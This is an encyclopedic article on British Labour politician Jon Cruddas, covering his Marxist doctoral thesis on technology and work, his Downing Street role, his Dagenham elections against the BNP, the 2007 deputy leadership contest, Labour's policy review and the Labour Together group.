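# Jon Cruddas: his career in the Labour Party and his writing on work

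## Education and work for the Labour Party before 2001

Jon Cruddas is a British politician and writer who was a Labour MP from 2001 to 2024, representing an east London constituency that grew up around a Ford car factory. His book *The Dignity of Labour* (2021) argues against the idea that machines will, or should, bring paid work to an end. His argument draws on his doctoral research, which covered Marx's economics and why firms adopt the machines they do, and on the more than ten years he then spent on the Labour Party's staff and in Downing Street, dealing with trade unions and employment law.

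### Building sites, Warwick and Wisconsin

Cruddas left school early and went to Australia, where, according to a profile of about 2013 in the American magazine *The Nation*, he worked in construction. He was an activist there in the builders' labourers' union. In *The Labour Party and the Future of Work I*, an interview for the journal *Renewal* (Pitts and Cruddas, 2021), he says the Australian sites gave him "a good education in the union movement".

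From Australia he went to the University of Warwick, a centre for industrial relations, the study of how employers, workers, unions and the state settle pay and conditions. The Nation gives economics as the subject of his first degree. He took a master's degree in industrial relations in 1985, with a dissertation on the construction labour market in Milton Keynes, and stayed on for a doctorate. In the years around the miners' strike of 1984–85, the Marxist left was arguing over what Margaret Thatcher's victories meant. Cruddas had supported Tony Benn, the leader of Labour's socialist left. He also came to agree with the historian Eric Hobsbawm, a Communist who urged the left to back social democratic parties wherever they had a chance of governing. This helps to explain why he went to work for a party that was moving towards the centre while he was writing a thesis on Marx.

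After Labour lost the 1987 election, he left for the University of Wisconsin–Madison on a research fellowship. His memories of Madison centre on the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who, he told Pitts, taught "a brilliant Marxism course". It is unclear whether Wright was teaching the course when Cruddas took it. Cruddas told The Nation that he took Wright's course but that Joel Rogers was teaching it. In his thesis acknowledgements, written in 1991, he thanks Rogers for lectures on Marxist social theory in 1988/89 and does not mention Wright. In the body of the thesis, he accuses Wright of never working out a position on Marx's theory of value and then deserting it.

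### The 1991 thesis

By the late 1980s "flexibility" had become the catchword of British industrial relations. One popular model, the "flexible firm", divided a workforce into a trained core who could switch between tasks and a fringe of part-timers, temporary staff and subcontractors whom the firm could take on and drop. Cruddas (1991) thought this model described employers' pursuit of flexibility without explaining it, and in *An Analysis of Value Theory, the Sphere of Production and Contemporary Approaches* he asked how to explain it. He had planned fieldwork on casual labour in construction, but scaled it down after deciding that he first had to sort out the theories available for interpreting it, so the finished work is almost entirely theoretical.

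Cruddas judges each theory by whether it can explain both why the relation between employer and employee lasts and why firms keep changing the way work is done. A theory that explains only the first has to attribute change to outside causes, such as a new invention or a shift in consumer taste. In chapters two and three he applies this test to mainstream economics, Max Weber's sociology and Oliver Williamson's transaction-cost theory, which explains the hierarchy inside firms by its efficiency. He concludes that all three fail. He sets out Marx's economics in chapter four, defends one reading of it against other Marxists in chapter five, and turns to labour process theory in chapter six. He then applies the results to the British economy in chapter seven and discusses historical explanation in a short endpiece.

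The argument starts from value theory, the branch of Marxist economics concerned with what gives goods their value and how labour is related to it. Marx looked at every piece of work in two ways. Concrete labour is a particular kind of work that makes a useful thing, such as welding a car door. Abstract labour is that same work as it counts socially when the car sells for money, which makes it comparable with the work behind bread, haircuts and anything else that money buys. Value depends on the average time that society needs for the job, so a welder who takes twice as long as other welders does not make a door worth twice as much.

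Cruddas insists, following the economist Diane Elson, that abstract labour dominates under capitalism because firms produce in order to sell. He rejects the older view, which he traces to David Ricardo, that the value of a product is the number of hours of labour that went into it. He says nobody can add up abstract labour in advance, because private work becomes social only through exchange. Critics objected that if value appears only in prices, it cannot also explain them. Cruddas answers that labour time is the internal measure of value and money the external one, and that the two can diverge, but only within limits. This meets the charge of circularity, but he also concedes that several of the theory's central terms are impossible to quantify, which makes it hard to see what observation would count against the theory.

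The theory does supply a motive for mechanisation that comes from inside the economy. C is what a firm spends on machines and materials, V is what it spends on wages, and S is the surplus value, meaning the value its workers add beyond their wages. The rate of profit is S / (C + V). Dividing top and bottom by V gives (S/V) / (C/V + 1), where S/V is the rate of exploitation and C/V is what Marx called the organic composition of capital, roughly spending on machinery relative to wages. If C is 100 and V and S are 50 each, profit is 50 on an outlay of 150, or a third. If C doubles and nothing else changes, profit falls to 50 on 250, or a fifth.

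Firms still mechanise. A firm that produces faster than average earns extra profit until its rivals catch up, and one that does not reinvest goes under. Employers also gain when they get more work for the same wages, which machinery helps them do. Cruddas stresses that the fall in profit is only a tendency, because cheaper materials, harder work, lower wages and foreign trade all counteract it. His argument relies on the mechanism behind this tendency. Competition between firms and conflict between employers and workers are both part of the social arrangement of production, and together they keep changing it.

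The thesis's central claim is therefore that the social relations of production "endogenously determine" the forces of production, meaning that who owns, who works and on what terms shapes the technology a society develops. Technological determinism holds the opposite, that technology develops by its own logic and that society and politics follow. Its most able Marxist defender was the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argued in 1978 that people keep improving their productive powers because they are rational and face scarcity, and that social relations take whatever form suits those powers. Cruddas calls this argument "quite brilliant" but thinks it is fundamentally wrong, because Cohen takes human rationality as given, outside history, and treats tools and skills as material things that can be described without mentioning the society that produced them.

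For historical support, Cruddas uses the economist Stephen Marglin, who had argued in 1974 that the first factories owed little or nothing to better machines. Capitalists brought workers under one roof to supervise them and control their hours, and the machinery came afterwards. Cruddas accepts this sequence but corrects Marglin's explanation. Closer supervision reduced idle time, so the early factory was more efficient from the owner's point of view even with the old tools. This is good evidence that control can come before invention, but it is a single case. Cruddas also quotes a passage, which Cohen could have used, where Marx says that capitalist relations can take hold only once production has reached a certain level.

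Chapter six is about labour process theory, the study of how employers get work out of the hours they pay for, and how workers resist or bargain over it. An employer hires a person's capacity to work for a set number of hours, but this does not settle how much work gets done. Harry Braverman founded the modern field in 1974 with *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, which argued that managers take the planning of work away from the people who do it, so that their jobs require less skill. Most of the sociologists who followed read Braverman as a technological determinist. Cruddas replies by quoting Braverman's statement that technology "is produced by social relations represented by capital", but he concedes that Braverman makes capital look all-powerful and gives workers little to do except react.

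Cruddas is much harder on Braverman's successors than on Braverman himself. Michael Burawoy, after fieldwork in a South Chicago machine shop, asked why workers work as hard as they do, and found part of the answer in a piece-rate system that they treated as a game. Andrew Friedman distinguished employers who give workers some leeway from those who watch them closely. Richard Edwards traced how control in American firms moved from the personal authority of the owner to the pace of the assembly line, and then to company rules and career ladders. Cruddas objects that all three dropped the theory of value or never held it, and so explain everything by managerial control. Borrowing a point from the economists Peter Nolan and P. K. Edwards, he argues that if control explained everything, a firm that found a lasting way to manage its workers would have abolished economic crisis. This objection is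 stronger against writers who meant to explain capitalism as a whole than against Burawoy, whose question about effort on the shop floor does not need a theory of crisis.

Chapter seven applies this to Britain. One school of writers blamed the country's troubles on the break-up of mass markets in the late 1960s and its failure to adopt flexible, computer-aided production. Cruddas points out that British industrial production had grown by only 2.9 per cent a year in 1961–70, against 5.7 per cent in Germany and 13.6 per cent in Japan, so the weakness was older than the supposed cause. He also challenges the "productivity miracle" that the Conservatives claimed for the 1980s. Manufacturing output per hour did rise by about half between 1979 and 1989. But firms had shed some two million manufacturing jobs, and output did not regain its 1979 level until 1987. Weakened unions had also conceded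 a faster pace of work, which raises productivity without making production more efficient.

A rise in output per worker does not show that new machines caused it. The page that makes this point is probably the most useful in the thesis for anyone looking for the effects of automation in economic statistics, and the point does not depend on accepting anything about abstract labour. Cruddas took most of it from Nolan, his supervisor, so the chapter applies Nolan's economics more than it tests the value theory that comes before it. In places the chapter cites unemployment figures up to May 1991 and a £345 million cut in training budgets, and reads like the briefings for party spokesmen that Cruddas was by then writing for a living.

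### Party headquarters and Downing Street

Cruddas told Pitts that he had come back from America thinking an academic career would be a political "cop-out". In late 1989 he took a vacant post in the Labour Party's research department, covering employment law, workers' rights, productivity and links with the unions. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, dated July 1991, he thanks his colleagues in the party's Policy Directorate. Neil Kinnock, then leader, was revising the party's programme, and Tony Blair had just become its employment spokesman. The party was debating whether to give up the closed shop, under which a workplace employs only union members, and whether to adopt the European approach of writing workers' rights into law. Cruddas got to know Blair while working on these questions.

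John Smith succeeded Kinnock in 1992 and fell out with the unions over "one member, one vote", a reform that reduced the weight of union block votes in the party. By his own account, Cruddas moved during this period to the General Secretary's office, which runs the party organisation. He says his first task there was to help arrange the 1994 leadership election, which Blair won after Smith's death. Cruddas stayed on, working for Larry Whitty and then for his successor as General Secretary, Tom Sawyer.

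When Labour won the 1997 election, he went with Blair to Downing Street as Deputy Political Secretary. His main task was to maintain relations between the Prime Minister and the unions. He told Pitts that he dealt with the introduction of the minimum wage, the regulation of working time, trade union recognition (the rules under which an employer must bargain with a union), some European legislation and relations with the Trades Union Congress, the unions' national federation. The Nation also reports that he worked on Britain's first national minimum-wage law and helped to undo some of Thatcher's union legislation. The magazine had interviewed him, so its account is not fully independent, and neither account credits him with a particular clause or wage rate. It is safest to describe him as the go-between on these measures, who could press the unions' case.

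Cruddas did not win every argument. He says that the Treasury preferred tax credits, payments from the state that top up low earnings, to an extension of collective bargaining, in which unions negotiate pay with employers. A tax credit raises a cleaner's income without adding to the employer's wage bill, whereas the employer pays for a rise negotiated by a union. As he recalls, the Treasury reasoned that under globalisation higher wage costs would price people out of work. He adds that the department "remained hostile" to the job redesign and union organisation that he and his allies were proposing.

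This is one side's recollection, some twenty years after the event, and Cruddas names no meeting or document. The Treasury's worry was also reasonable for any trade in which employers could move the work abroad. The government did not rely on transfers alone, since the minimum wage put a cost on employers, and the quarrel as he describes it was about how much further to go. His position fits his 1991 view that the terms of work decide how firms use people and machines. Someone with that view would not be content with a policy that only corrects incomes afterwards.

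By the end of Blair's first term, Cruddas was disillusioned. "You could see the party becoming more orthodox; the energy was drying up," he told The Nation. Dagenham Labour chose him as its candidate in 2000, and he left the staff when he was elected to Parliament in June 2001. As a backbencher, he voted against Blair's government several times.

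## MP for Dagenham and the 2007 deputy leadership contest

### Ford, housing and the British National Party

Cruddas won Dagenham in June 2001. The seat had returned Labour MPs since its creation in 1945. The Ford works there once employed more than 40,000 people, and many local families lived on the Becontree estate, whose 24,000 houses were built after the First World War. According to Prospect's *The fight of his life*, a report from the 2010 election campaign, local people around 1980 could take for granted a well-paid manual job, often at Ford, and a council house with a garden.

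By the time Cruddas arrived, neither a job at Ford nor a council home was certain. Ford cut back production in 2001, and by 2010 it employed only a few thousand people in Dagenham. Margaret Thatcher's right to buy, which let council tenants buy their homes at a discount, had shrunk the stock of council housing, and the council had built almost nothing to replace it. In 2010 Cruddas said he had just dug the footings for the borough's first new council home in 25 years. A small semi-detached house cost about £170,000, a third of the price in some other parts of London, so people moved to the borough for cheap homes. In 1991 only 6.8 per cent of the borough's population was non-white. Between 2001 and 2011 the White British share of the population fell by 31.4 percentage points, the largest fall in England and Wales.

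The British National Party (BNP), a far-right party that campaigned against immigration, took only 1,378 votes in Dagenham in 2001, or 5 per cent. The larger change that year was the fall in turnout to below half. Labour's vote dropped from 23,759 in 1997 to 15,784. Cruddas won a majority of 8,693, which looked safe, with the votes of only about 27 per cent of registered electors. In 2005 his majority slipped to 7,605 and the BNP's share rose to 9.3 per cent. A year later the BNP won 12 of the 51 seats on Barking and Dagenham council.

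Cruddas attributed support for the BNP to a feeling that the "tacit covenant" between Labour and the traditional working class about housing, work and neighbourliness had broken. He often described an 86-year-old woman who pointed across the street at an old mattress in a neighbour's front garden. He took it as a sign of abandonment, and backed a scheme under which the council asked residents to clear such gardens, or cleared them and charged the occupier. YouGov polling gives his account some support, since the trait BNP voters most often shared was insecurity, not hostility to immigration. But the two were hard to separate in practice. A mother of six in a Dagenham pub, for example, told Prospect that non-white people got all the good houses and took all the good jobs.

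Cruddas said of immigration that "we had too many people coming too fast" and that it had served as a "21st century incomes policy". An incomes policy is a government's attempt to hold down pay, which British governments had tried openly in the 1960s and 1970s. He was accusing New Labour, the party's leadership and programme under Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, of letting migrant labour hold down pay while doing too little to protect people at work. On this view, much of the harm comes from the terms on which employers can hire, so stronger employment law would be part of the remedy. Dagenham alone cannot prove that immigration held down wages, because the cuts at Ford and the sale of council houses would have hurt the same families without any immigration.

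Cruddas was more cautious about who should get the houses. In 2007 Margaret Hodge, the Labour MP for neighbouring Barking, proposed that years of residence should count towards priority for a council home, and her colleague Alan Johnson accused her of pandering to the BNP. Cruddas thought the shortage of homes mattered more, but he accepted that a points system could be one of the remedies. The Prospect writer, who is related to Hodge, raised a good objection to this communitarian politics, which gives weight to a community's shared standards. The writer asked what happens when most neighbours object to a woman's niqab, if they may already insist that someone remove a mattress from private property. A rule confined to nuisances such as rubbish would separate the two cases, but Cruddas answered only that such questions were "issue specific".

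### A rebel who voted for the Iraq war

Cruddas voted against university top-up fees, which raised what students paid towards tuition, and against foundation trusts, which gave hospitals more independence from central government. He also opposed trust schools, the government's asylum legislation and the renewal of Trident, Britain's submarine-based nuclear weapons. He supported direct public investment in council housing and a Trade Union Freedom Bill. But in 2003 he voted for British participation in the invasion of Iraq, the decision that did most to turn Labour members against Blair, though he later said he had been "mistaken".

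### The 2007 deputy leadership contest

John Prescott, Labour's deputy leader and Deputy Prime Minister, said in September 2006 that he would leave when Blair did. Cruddas announced the same month that he would stand for the party post. He did not want to be Deputy Prime Minister or have the country residence that might come with that office. He wanted to be a "transmission belt" between the leadership and the grassroots. His programme came from *Fit for Purpose*, a pamphlet on party renewal that he had written with the journalist John Harris, with funding from the left-of-centre pressure group Compass. He also campaigned for more housing.

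Each candidate needed nominations from 45 Labour MPs. Cruddas got 49, while Alan Johnson, then Education Secretary, led with 73. The other candidates were Harriet Harman, Hilary Benn, Peter Hain and Hazel Blears. Two big unions, Amicus and the Transport and General Workers' Union, backed Cruddas, and he raised £143,000 in donations, more than any other candidate except Hain.

Labour chose its deputy leader through an electoral college with three sections: MPs and members of the European Parliament, individual party members, and members of affiliated organisations, mostly trade unions. Each section counted for a third of the result, however many people voted in it. In *One MP, 845 Members' Votes*, Anderson (2007) calculated that if all 371 parliamentarians, 180,000 members and just over three million affiliated voters took part, one MP's vote would weigh as much as 485 members' votes or more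 than 8,000 trade unionists' votes. The headline has the digits of 485 in the wrong order.

Many of those eligible did not vote. Ministry of Truth, a political blog, put turnout at 99 per cent of parliamentarians, 53 per cent of members and 8 per cent of affiliated voters. Clare Short, who had resigned from Blair's cabinet over Iraq, published the number of first-preference votes in *The short answer*. Members cast 96,756, and her figures for the union section add up to 215,617. On these numbers, an MP's ballot counted as much as about 260 members' ballots or nearly 590 union-section ballots. Low turnout therefore gave each trade unionist who voted much more weight than Anderson's calculation implied.

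Voters ranked the candidates. If nobody had more than half of the college, the candidate in last place dropped out and those ballots went to the next preference marked on them. Johnston (2026), in *Leadership elections*, a House of Commons Library briefing, gives these shares of the whole college, in per cent:

| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
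| Harriet Harman | 18.9 | 21.2 | 25.9 | 33.6 | 50.4 |
| Alan Johnson | 18.2 | 23.7 | 27.9 | 36.4 | 49.6 |
| Jon Cruddas | 19.4 | 20.4 | 23.9 | 30.1 | – |
| Hilary Benn | 16.4 | 18.2 | 22.3 | – | – |
| Peter Hain | 15.3 | 16.4 | – | – | – |
| Hazel Blears | 11.8 | – | – | – | – |

Cruddas owed his first-round lead to the unions. He took 27 per cent of the affiliated section, ahead of Hain on 20. Among party members he came third with 17 per cent, behind Harman and Benn, and among parliamentarians he came fifth of six with 14 per cent. He led the affiliated section in every round until he was eliminated.

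Cruddas lost because too few of the other candidates' supporters ranked him highly. Each time a candidate was eliminated, his share of the vote grew by less than that of any other remaining candidate. When Blears went out, he gained one percentage point and Johnson gained 5.5. When Benn went out, Cruddas gained about six points, Harman nearly eight and Johnson more than eight, which left Cruddas third.

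The transfer of Cruddas's votes then decided the contest, taking Harman from 2.8 points behind Johnson to less than one point ahead. Cruddas's union votes split almost evenly between them, but his parliamentary votes went to Harman by about two to one, and she also received more of his votes from party members. Bright (2007) wrote in *Democracy is good for you* that Harman won on the votes of party members. They were the only section where she beat Johnson in the last round, but she would not have overtaken him without the Cruddas transfers.

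It is harder to say how many people voted for Cruddas because of his views. His 58,800 first preferences in the union section came from less than 2 per cent of those entitled to vote in it. Luke Akehurst, a blogger on the right of the party, repeated gossip from the count that union members had mostly followed their executives' advice. That is hearsay from an opponent, but it would explain why Cruddas did so much better in the unions than elsewhere.

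A different electoral system could have helped or hurt Cruddas. *Everybody's Fifth Choice* (2007), a blog post written on the day of the result, estimated that he had about 82,000 first preferences, far more than anyone else, and guessed that he would have won an equal-weight ballot of members and trade unionists. Short's figures give a lower total of about 75,000, which is still about 21,000 ahead of Hain in second place. Both totals are of ballots rather than people, since some people voted in more than one section. In a ballot of party members alone, he would have been third on first preferences.

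Short saw little political difference between the candidates, apart from what she called a "gentle critique" from Cruddas. He had said openly that Iraq was wrong and that the grassroots were withering, and had asked for more generosity towards failed asylum seekers. One member in six gave him a first preference, which she thought revealing about the people who had stayed in the party after so many critics of New Labour had left. Ministry of Truth interpreted the same votes more positively, placing the membership somewhere between Benn and Harman and so in the mainstream centre-left. Both readings fit the figures, which show that a sizeable minority of members backed Cruddas, but not whether they did so for his position on housing or Iraq or for his idea of the deputy's job.

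Cruddas got much of what he wanted on that last point. Brown, who had become leader unopposed, made Harman party chair and left the office of Deputy Prime Minister vacant. He also put housing near the top of his agenda. Ministry of Truth concluded that Cruddas had lost the contest but won most of the arguments.

### The defeat of the BNP and the later elections

Boundary changes abolished the Dagenham seat in 2010, and Cruddas stood in its main successor, Dagenham and Rainham. The new seat took in three wards of Havering, where, as OnLondon's *Election 2019* notes, residents' associations were strong and the Conservatives led the council. Based on the 2005 votes, Labour would have had a majority of about 5,950 in the new seat. Cruddas won by 2,630, with the Conservatives second and the BNP third. The BNP's leader, Nick Griffin, also came third in Barking, where he stood against Hodge. The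 BNP had hoped to become the largest group on Barking and Dagenham council, but it lost all 12 of its seats, and Labour won all 51 seats on the council.

Labour had spent months canvassing door to door, with small teams finding its supporters and waverers and then getting them to the polls. Hodge said her campaign had made personal contact with more than two thirds of the electorate. Hope not Hate, an anti-fascist group outside the party, campaigned for Cruddas. He had also worked through churches and mosques to reach streets that Labour had neglected. Prospect's *Jon Cruddas on ‘doing God’ in politics* (2025), which draws on an interview with him, credits local congregations with the eventual rout.

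These efforts overlapped, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed. The council election also fell on the same day as a general election, which brings out many people who don't usually vote in local elections. The BNP's share of the parliamentary vote in Dagenham and Rainham rose by about six points from the estimated 2005 figure, to 11.2 per cent. This suggests that the campaign beat the BNP mainly by bringing out other voters rather than by winning over BNP supporters.

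The later results fit that reading. In 2015 the BNP got only 151 votes, but the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which wanted Britain to leave the European Union, rose from 3.5 per cent to 29.8 per cent and came second. About 70 per cent of the constituency's voters backed leaving in the 2016 referendum. In *The Canary Down the Coalmine*, an article for *The Political Quarterly*, Cruddas argues that the forces behind the rise and fall of the BNP in Dagenham foreshadowed the rise of authoritarian populism, a politics that sets "the people" against an elite and promises order under a strong leader. The sequence of votes in Dagenham supports his argument there. But UKIP also did well in towns with few immigrants, so Dagenham's rapid population change cannot be the general cause. The loss of secure work, which Dagenham shared with many of those towns, is a more likely one.

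Cruddas's majority was 4,980 in 2015 and 4,652 in 2017. In 2019, when the seat was a key Conservative target, his majority fell to 293. Cruddas (2020) suggested that a strongly Leave seat that Labour had held might offer lessons for the debate about the party's future coalition. But the margin was so small that he would have lost if about one in ten of the Brexit Party's 2,887 voters had chosen the Conservative instead.

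In August 2022 he announced that he would stand down at the next general election, and he left the Commons on 30 May 2024. His successor, Margaret Mullane, held the seat for Labour by 7,173 votes. Reform UK, a right-wing populist party that grew out of the Brexit Party, came second with 24.2 per cent. By April 2025, UnHerd (2025) was discussing what Reform would inherit if it won Dagenham.

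## Labour's policy review, the party's factions and its history, 2012 to 2026

Cruddas did not stand for the leadership after Labour's defeat in 2010, saying he would rather influence policy. He endorsed David Miliband, who lost to his brother Ed. In May 2012 Ed Miliband brought Cruddas into the shadow cabinet as policy coordinator, to run the review preparing Labour's programme for the 2015 election. Cruddas had refused to join the last Labour government because he thought it was going the wrong way. The Nation suggested that by choosing him Miliband might be repudiating the whole New Labour project.

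### The policy review

Shadow ministers oversaw the review's work on their own subjects, with help from outside experts, and Cruddas's team held more than 50 public events. The party then merged the results with the reports of its National Policy Forum, where representatives of members, unions and MPs agree policy. The forum ratified the final document in Milton Keynes in July 2014.

Cruddas assumed that a Labour government would have no money to spare and would have to change institutions instead. It would move power out of Whitehall, spend on preventing problems rather than treating them, and expect people to contribute in return for what they received. In a June 2014 interview with the New Statesman, he named Labour's "centralised" and even "authoritarian" tendencies among the main obstacles to the party accepting these ideas, and said "the jury's out" on whether they would get into its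 formal programme.

That September he and Jonathan Rutherford, an academic who worked on the review, published the thinking behind it in a pamphlet, *One Nation* (Cruddas and Rutherford, 2014). They took as a guide a paper that the Conservative politician Keith Joseph had written for Thatcher's shadow cabinet in 1975, which laid out the ideas of Thatcherism. Their own main source was *The Great Transformation* (1944) by the economic historian Karl Polanyi. Polanyi argued that governments imposed free markets during the industrial revolution, and in doing so turned land, money and human labour into commodities. People protected themselves by forming unions, building societies and co-operatives, and Cruddas and Rutherford place the Labour Party in this "countermovement". They say that Thatcher's governments repeated the process in the 1980s and had to centralise the state to free the markets.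 Their remedy is to strengthen the institutions between the state and the market.

The pamphlet turns this into five principles, each with a sample policy:

| Principle | Meaning | Sample policy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Reform institutions to deal with the causes of economic problems | Regional banks, supported by a British Investment Bank, to lend to businesses |
| Devolution | Share power with people and places | Larger budgets for English cities and counties, and extra income from business rates for councils that combine |
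| Prevention | Spend early to avoid higher costs later | 200,000 new homes a year by 2020 |
| Collaboration | Public services in one place pool their funds | One service for physical health, mental health and social care |
| Contribution | Citizens give as well as receive | For 18- to 21-year-olds without the skills for work, an allowance that depends on training and parental income, in place of jobseeker's allowance |

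The housing policy is the clearest example of reform without extra spending. Thirty years earlier, £80 of every £100 spent on housing had gone into building homes and £20 into housing benefit, which helps tenants pay their rent. By 2014, £5 went into building and £95 into benefit. Cruddas and Rutherford wanted councils to negotiate lower rents for tenants on benefit and keep part of the saving if they spent it on new homes. The logic is sound, but they do not estimate how much money this would raise, and a council would have to secure lower rents before it had any savings to spend on building.

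Cruddas did not like every policy in the pamphlet. That summer the Sunday Times had obtained a recording of him at a meeting of the pressure group Compass. According to the Morning Star's *John Cruddas attacks Labour's 'cynical' policy-making*, he called the plan to cut jobseeker's allowance for 18- to 21-year-olds "punitive". He also complained of "cynical nuggets of policy" and of a "profound dead hand at the centre" that blocked bolder plans. A few weeks later he presented much the same benefit change as an example of contribution. As a member of the shadow cabinet he had to defend its decisions, so the pamphlet is a better guide to his general ideas than to his opinion of each measure.

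Labour's 2015 manifesto contained versions of all five policies: the investment bank and regional banks, an English Devolution Act, the 200,000 homes, a joined-up health and care service and the youth allowance. But Miliband dropped the argument that was meant to connect them, and LabourList's *New Labour Together group to push agenda on devolution* says that he "effectively sidelined" Cruddas when the manifesto was being written. After the election, the MPs Lisa Nandy and Steve Reed complained that many of the review's radical ideas had never formed part of the campaign, including devolution, a real voice for workers, and the importance of family, community and national identity. They were launching a group to promote these ideas, so they had a reason to say that nobody had tried them. Still, Labour seems to have hardly mentioned devolution to voters, despite promising it in the manifesto.

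Reactions to the pamphlet did not follow party lines. Bentley (2014), writing for the right-leaning think tank Civitas, welcomed it as a philosophical treatise that came to terms with the small-c conservatism New Labour had neglected. Finlayson (2015), in *Labour's new identity politics*, a review essay for *Renewal*, thought it better than two other Labour collections of the time because it outlined a real political analysis. But he pointed out that it was not an official party publication and that Miliband had not endorsed it.

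Finlayson's main objection was about power. Cruddas and Rutherford describe democracy as a practice in which opposed interests meet, recognise one another and negotiate a common good. Finlayson replied that the wealthy recognise the powerless perfectly well, know that reconciliation would mean giving up wealth and power, and will not do so without a fight. This criticism is awkward for Cruddas in particular, given his 1991 thesis. The pamphlet says that a common good can break down and need renegotiating, but it says much less about what would make an employer negotiate.

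Finlayson also rejected the claim that the New Right, the free-market movement behind Thatcher, was exhausted. He thought its deeper project, using the state to run society in the interests of the economy, was still going on. The Conservatives' victory in 2015 suggests that the New Right at least had more electoral strength than Cruddas and Rutherford supposed.

### Blue Labour

Much of *One Nation* overlaps with Blue Labour, a current in the party that stresses work, family, faith and place. The academic Maurice Glasman began Blue Labour in 2009, and Cruddas became one of its leading thinkers. Cruddas kept working with Glasman during the policy review, and the pamphlet uses Glasman's account of what the labour movement stood for.

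New Labour's strategists had concluded that the British were not very left-wing and cared mostly about their own families' prospects. Finlayson explains that Blue Labour agrees that the British are not very left-wing but draws left-wing conclusions from this. People who are attached to their families, neighbours and traditions have good reason to resent an economy that moves jobs away, drives up rents and leaves parents no time at home. Cruddas also came to this position by watching Dagenham lose its secure jobs and council houses, and he often credited Catholic social teaching, the church's doctrine on work and mutual obligation, with shaping his politics.

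Attachment to a place can turn people against newcomers as easily as against employers or landlords. Many voters in Dagenham objected to the change in their neighbourhood itself, and the stronger employment law that Cruddas favoured would address wages but not that objection.

### Why Labour lost in 2015

Cruddas led an inquiry into the causes of the defeat. He published results from August 2015, during a leadership contest, and the full report came out in May 2016. In his poll, some 58 per cent of people agreed that "we" must live within our means, so cutting the deficit, the gap between what the government spends and what it raises, was the top priority; 16 per cent disagreed. Cruddas concluded that voters had rejected Labour because they saw it as opposed to austerity, the Conservatives' programme of spending cuts.

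Labour activists accused him of asking leading questions, the Morning Star reported in *Activists blast Cruddas for ‘leading questions’*. The party's right used the findings against Jeremy Corbyn, the anti-austerity candidate. The activists had a point, because the statement ties a disputed policy to household good sense that few people would reject. Anyone who wanted to live within their means but thought jobs or the health service more urgent had no good way to answer. Asking people to weigh the deficit against other priorities would have been a fairer test.

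The inference is also open to the objection, made in Left Futures' *The Cruddas Report and winning in 2020* (2016), that Labour had never put forward an anti-austerity programme, so its defeat could not show how voters would have responded to one. The policy review supports this objection, because *One Nation* had promised to eliminate the deficit within a parliament and to stop borrowing for day-to-day spending. A narrower conclusion about Labour's economic competence has better support. Queen Mary University of London reported Cruddas's view that voters thought the Conservatives unfair on the economy but did "not trust Labour with their taxes". Left Futures accepted much of the finding about economic competence, and blamed Labour's confused message and its failure to defend its record in government.

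The report sorted voters into three groups by their values. Pioneers, 34 per cent of the total, were socially liberal and idealistic. Prospectors, 37 per cent, were pragmatic and wanted to get on in life. Settlers, 29 per cent, were socially conservative and valued order, family and community. Pioneers made up a growing share of Labour's support as the party lost prospectors to the Conservatives and settlers to the UK Independence Party. Even if every pioneer had voted Labour, the party would have had only about a third of the vote. Cruddas wanted Labour to become pro-business, to restore a politics of obligation and national renewal, and to accept a federal United Kingdom with a separate English Labour Party.

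Left Futures thought this too passive. It argued that a party can change what voters think, that the values method itself allows for people moving between groups, and that a turn to the right on immigration or welfare would demoralise the members Corbyn had inspired. The disagreement is partly about time, since a party can hope to change people's values over decades but has to fight each election with voters as they are. The electoral arithmetic was also less strict than it looked, since Labour won a landslide in 2024 on about 34 per cent of the vote when the vote on the right was split.

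### Corbyn, Labour Together and Starmer

Cruddas helped Corbyn on to the leadership ballot paper in June 2015 as one of the 36 MPs who nominated him, when a candidate needed 35. A nomination did not commit an MP to voting for the candidate. In 2016 Cruddas backed Owen Smith's failed attempt to replace Corbyn, and in 2020 he supported Nandy in the leadership contest, which Keir Starmer won.

In October 2015 Cruddas launched Labour Together with Nandy, Reed and two council leaders. They described it as a "unity project" and intended it to continue the policy review's work on devolution. Cruddas and Glasman persuaded two donors, Trevor Chinn and Martin Taylor, to give the first £75,000. The group later became famous for its work under Morgan McSweeney, an ally of Cruddas from the campaign against the BNP in Barking. McSweeney ran it from 2017, used it to oppose Corbyn's leadership, and left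 to manage Starmer's leadership campaign.

The group's original purpose is still disputed. Very Public Sociologist's *The Banality of Morgan McSweeney* (2025), a post on a left-wing blog, dismisses the idea of a broad front and says McSweeney set the group up as his vehicle against Corbyn and the left. The company's records count against the claim that he set it up. Companies House's *LABOUR TOGETHER LIMITED* shows that Cruddas, Nandy and Reed became directors on 31 March 2016, more than a year before McSweeney became company secretary. The blog may still be right about what the group became under McSweeney, and Cruddas was on the board throughout that period.

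The register shows that Cruddas resigned as a director of Labour Together on 18 January 2023, though some accounts date his departure to that summer, when he publicly attacked Starmer's leadership. The Electoral Commission fined the group in 2021 for failing to declare donations on time between 2017 and 2020. Cruddas was a director in those years, but that does not show that he knew about the missing declarations. LabourList (2026) reported that Josh Simons, another former director, had resigned as a minister after allegations that the group commissioned a report falsely linking journalists to pro-Russian propaganda. Simons said that the adviser on ministerial standards had cleared him of wrongdoing. The group ordered that report well after Cruddas had left the board.

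By then Cruddas was a critic of the leadership that Labour Together had helped to install. In July 2023 Neal Lawson, the head of Compass, said he faced expulsion from the party over an old tweet that appeared to endorse co-operation with other parties. The Independent reported Cruddas as saying that a "right-wing, illiberal faction" had taken over Labour and was conducting a "witch-hunt". He had been just as harsh about Corbyn. According to Prospect, he denounced Corbyn as a Trotskyite tribute act before he condemned Starmer's purges as Labour Leninism. His changes of side are better explained as objections to whichever faction was excluding the others than as moves between left and right.

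### A Century of Labour

In January 2024, a hundred years after the first Labour government took office, Cruddas published *A Century of Labour*, which sorts the party's history by three ideas of justice. The first concerns human welfare and how a society shares out its wealth, the second rights and liberty, and the third virtue, meaning people's ability to flourish as ethical beings. A higher minimum wage would serve the first idea, a law protecting free speech the second, and an apprenticeship that gives a young person a craft to be proud of the third. Cruddas told Warwick Business School that "Labour succeeds when it pulls these three together."

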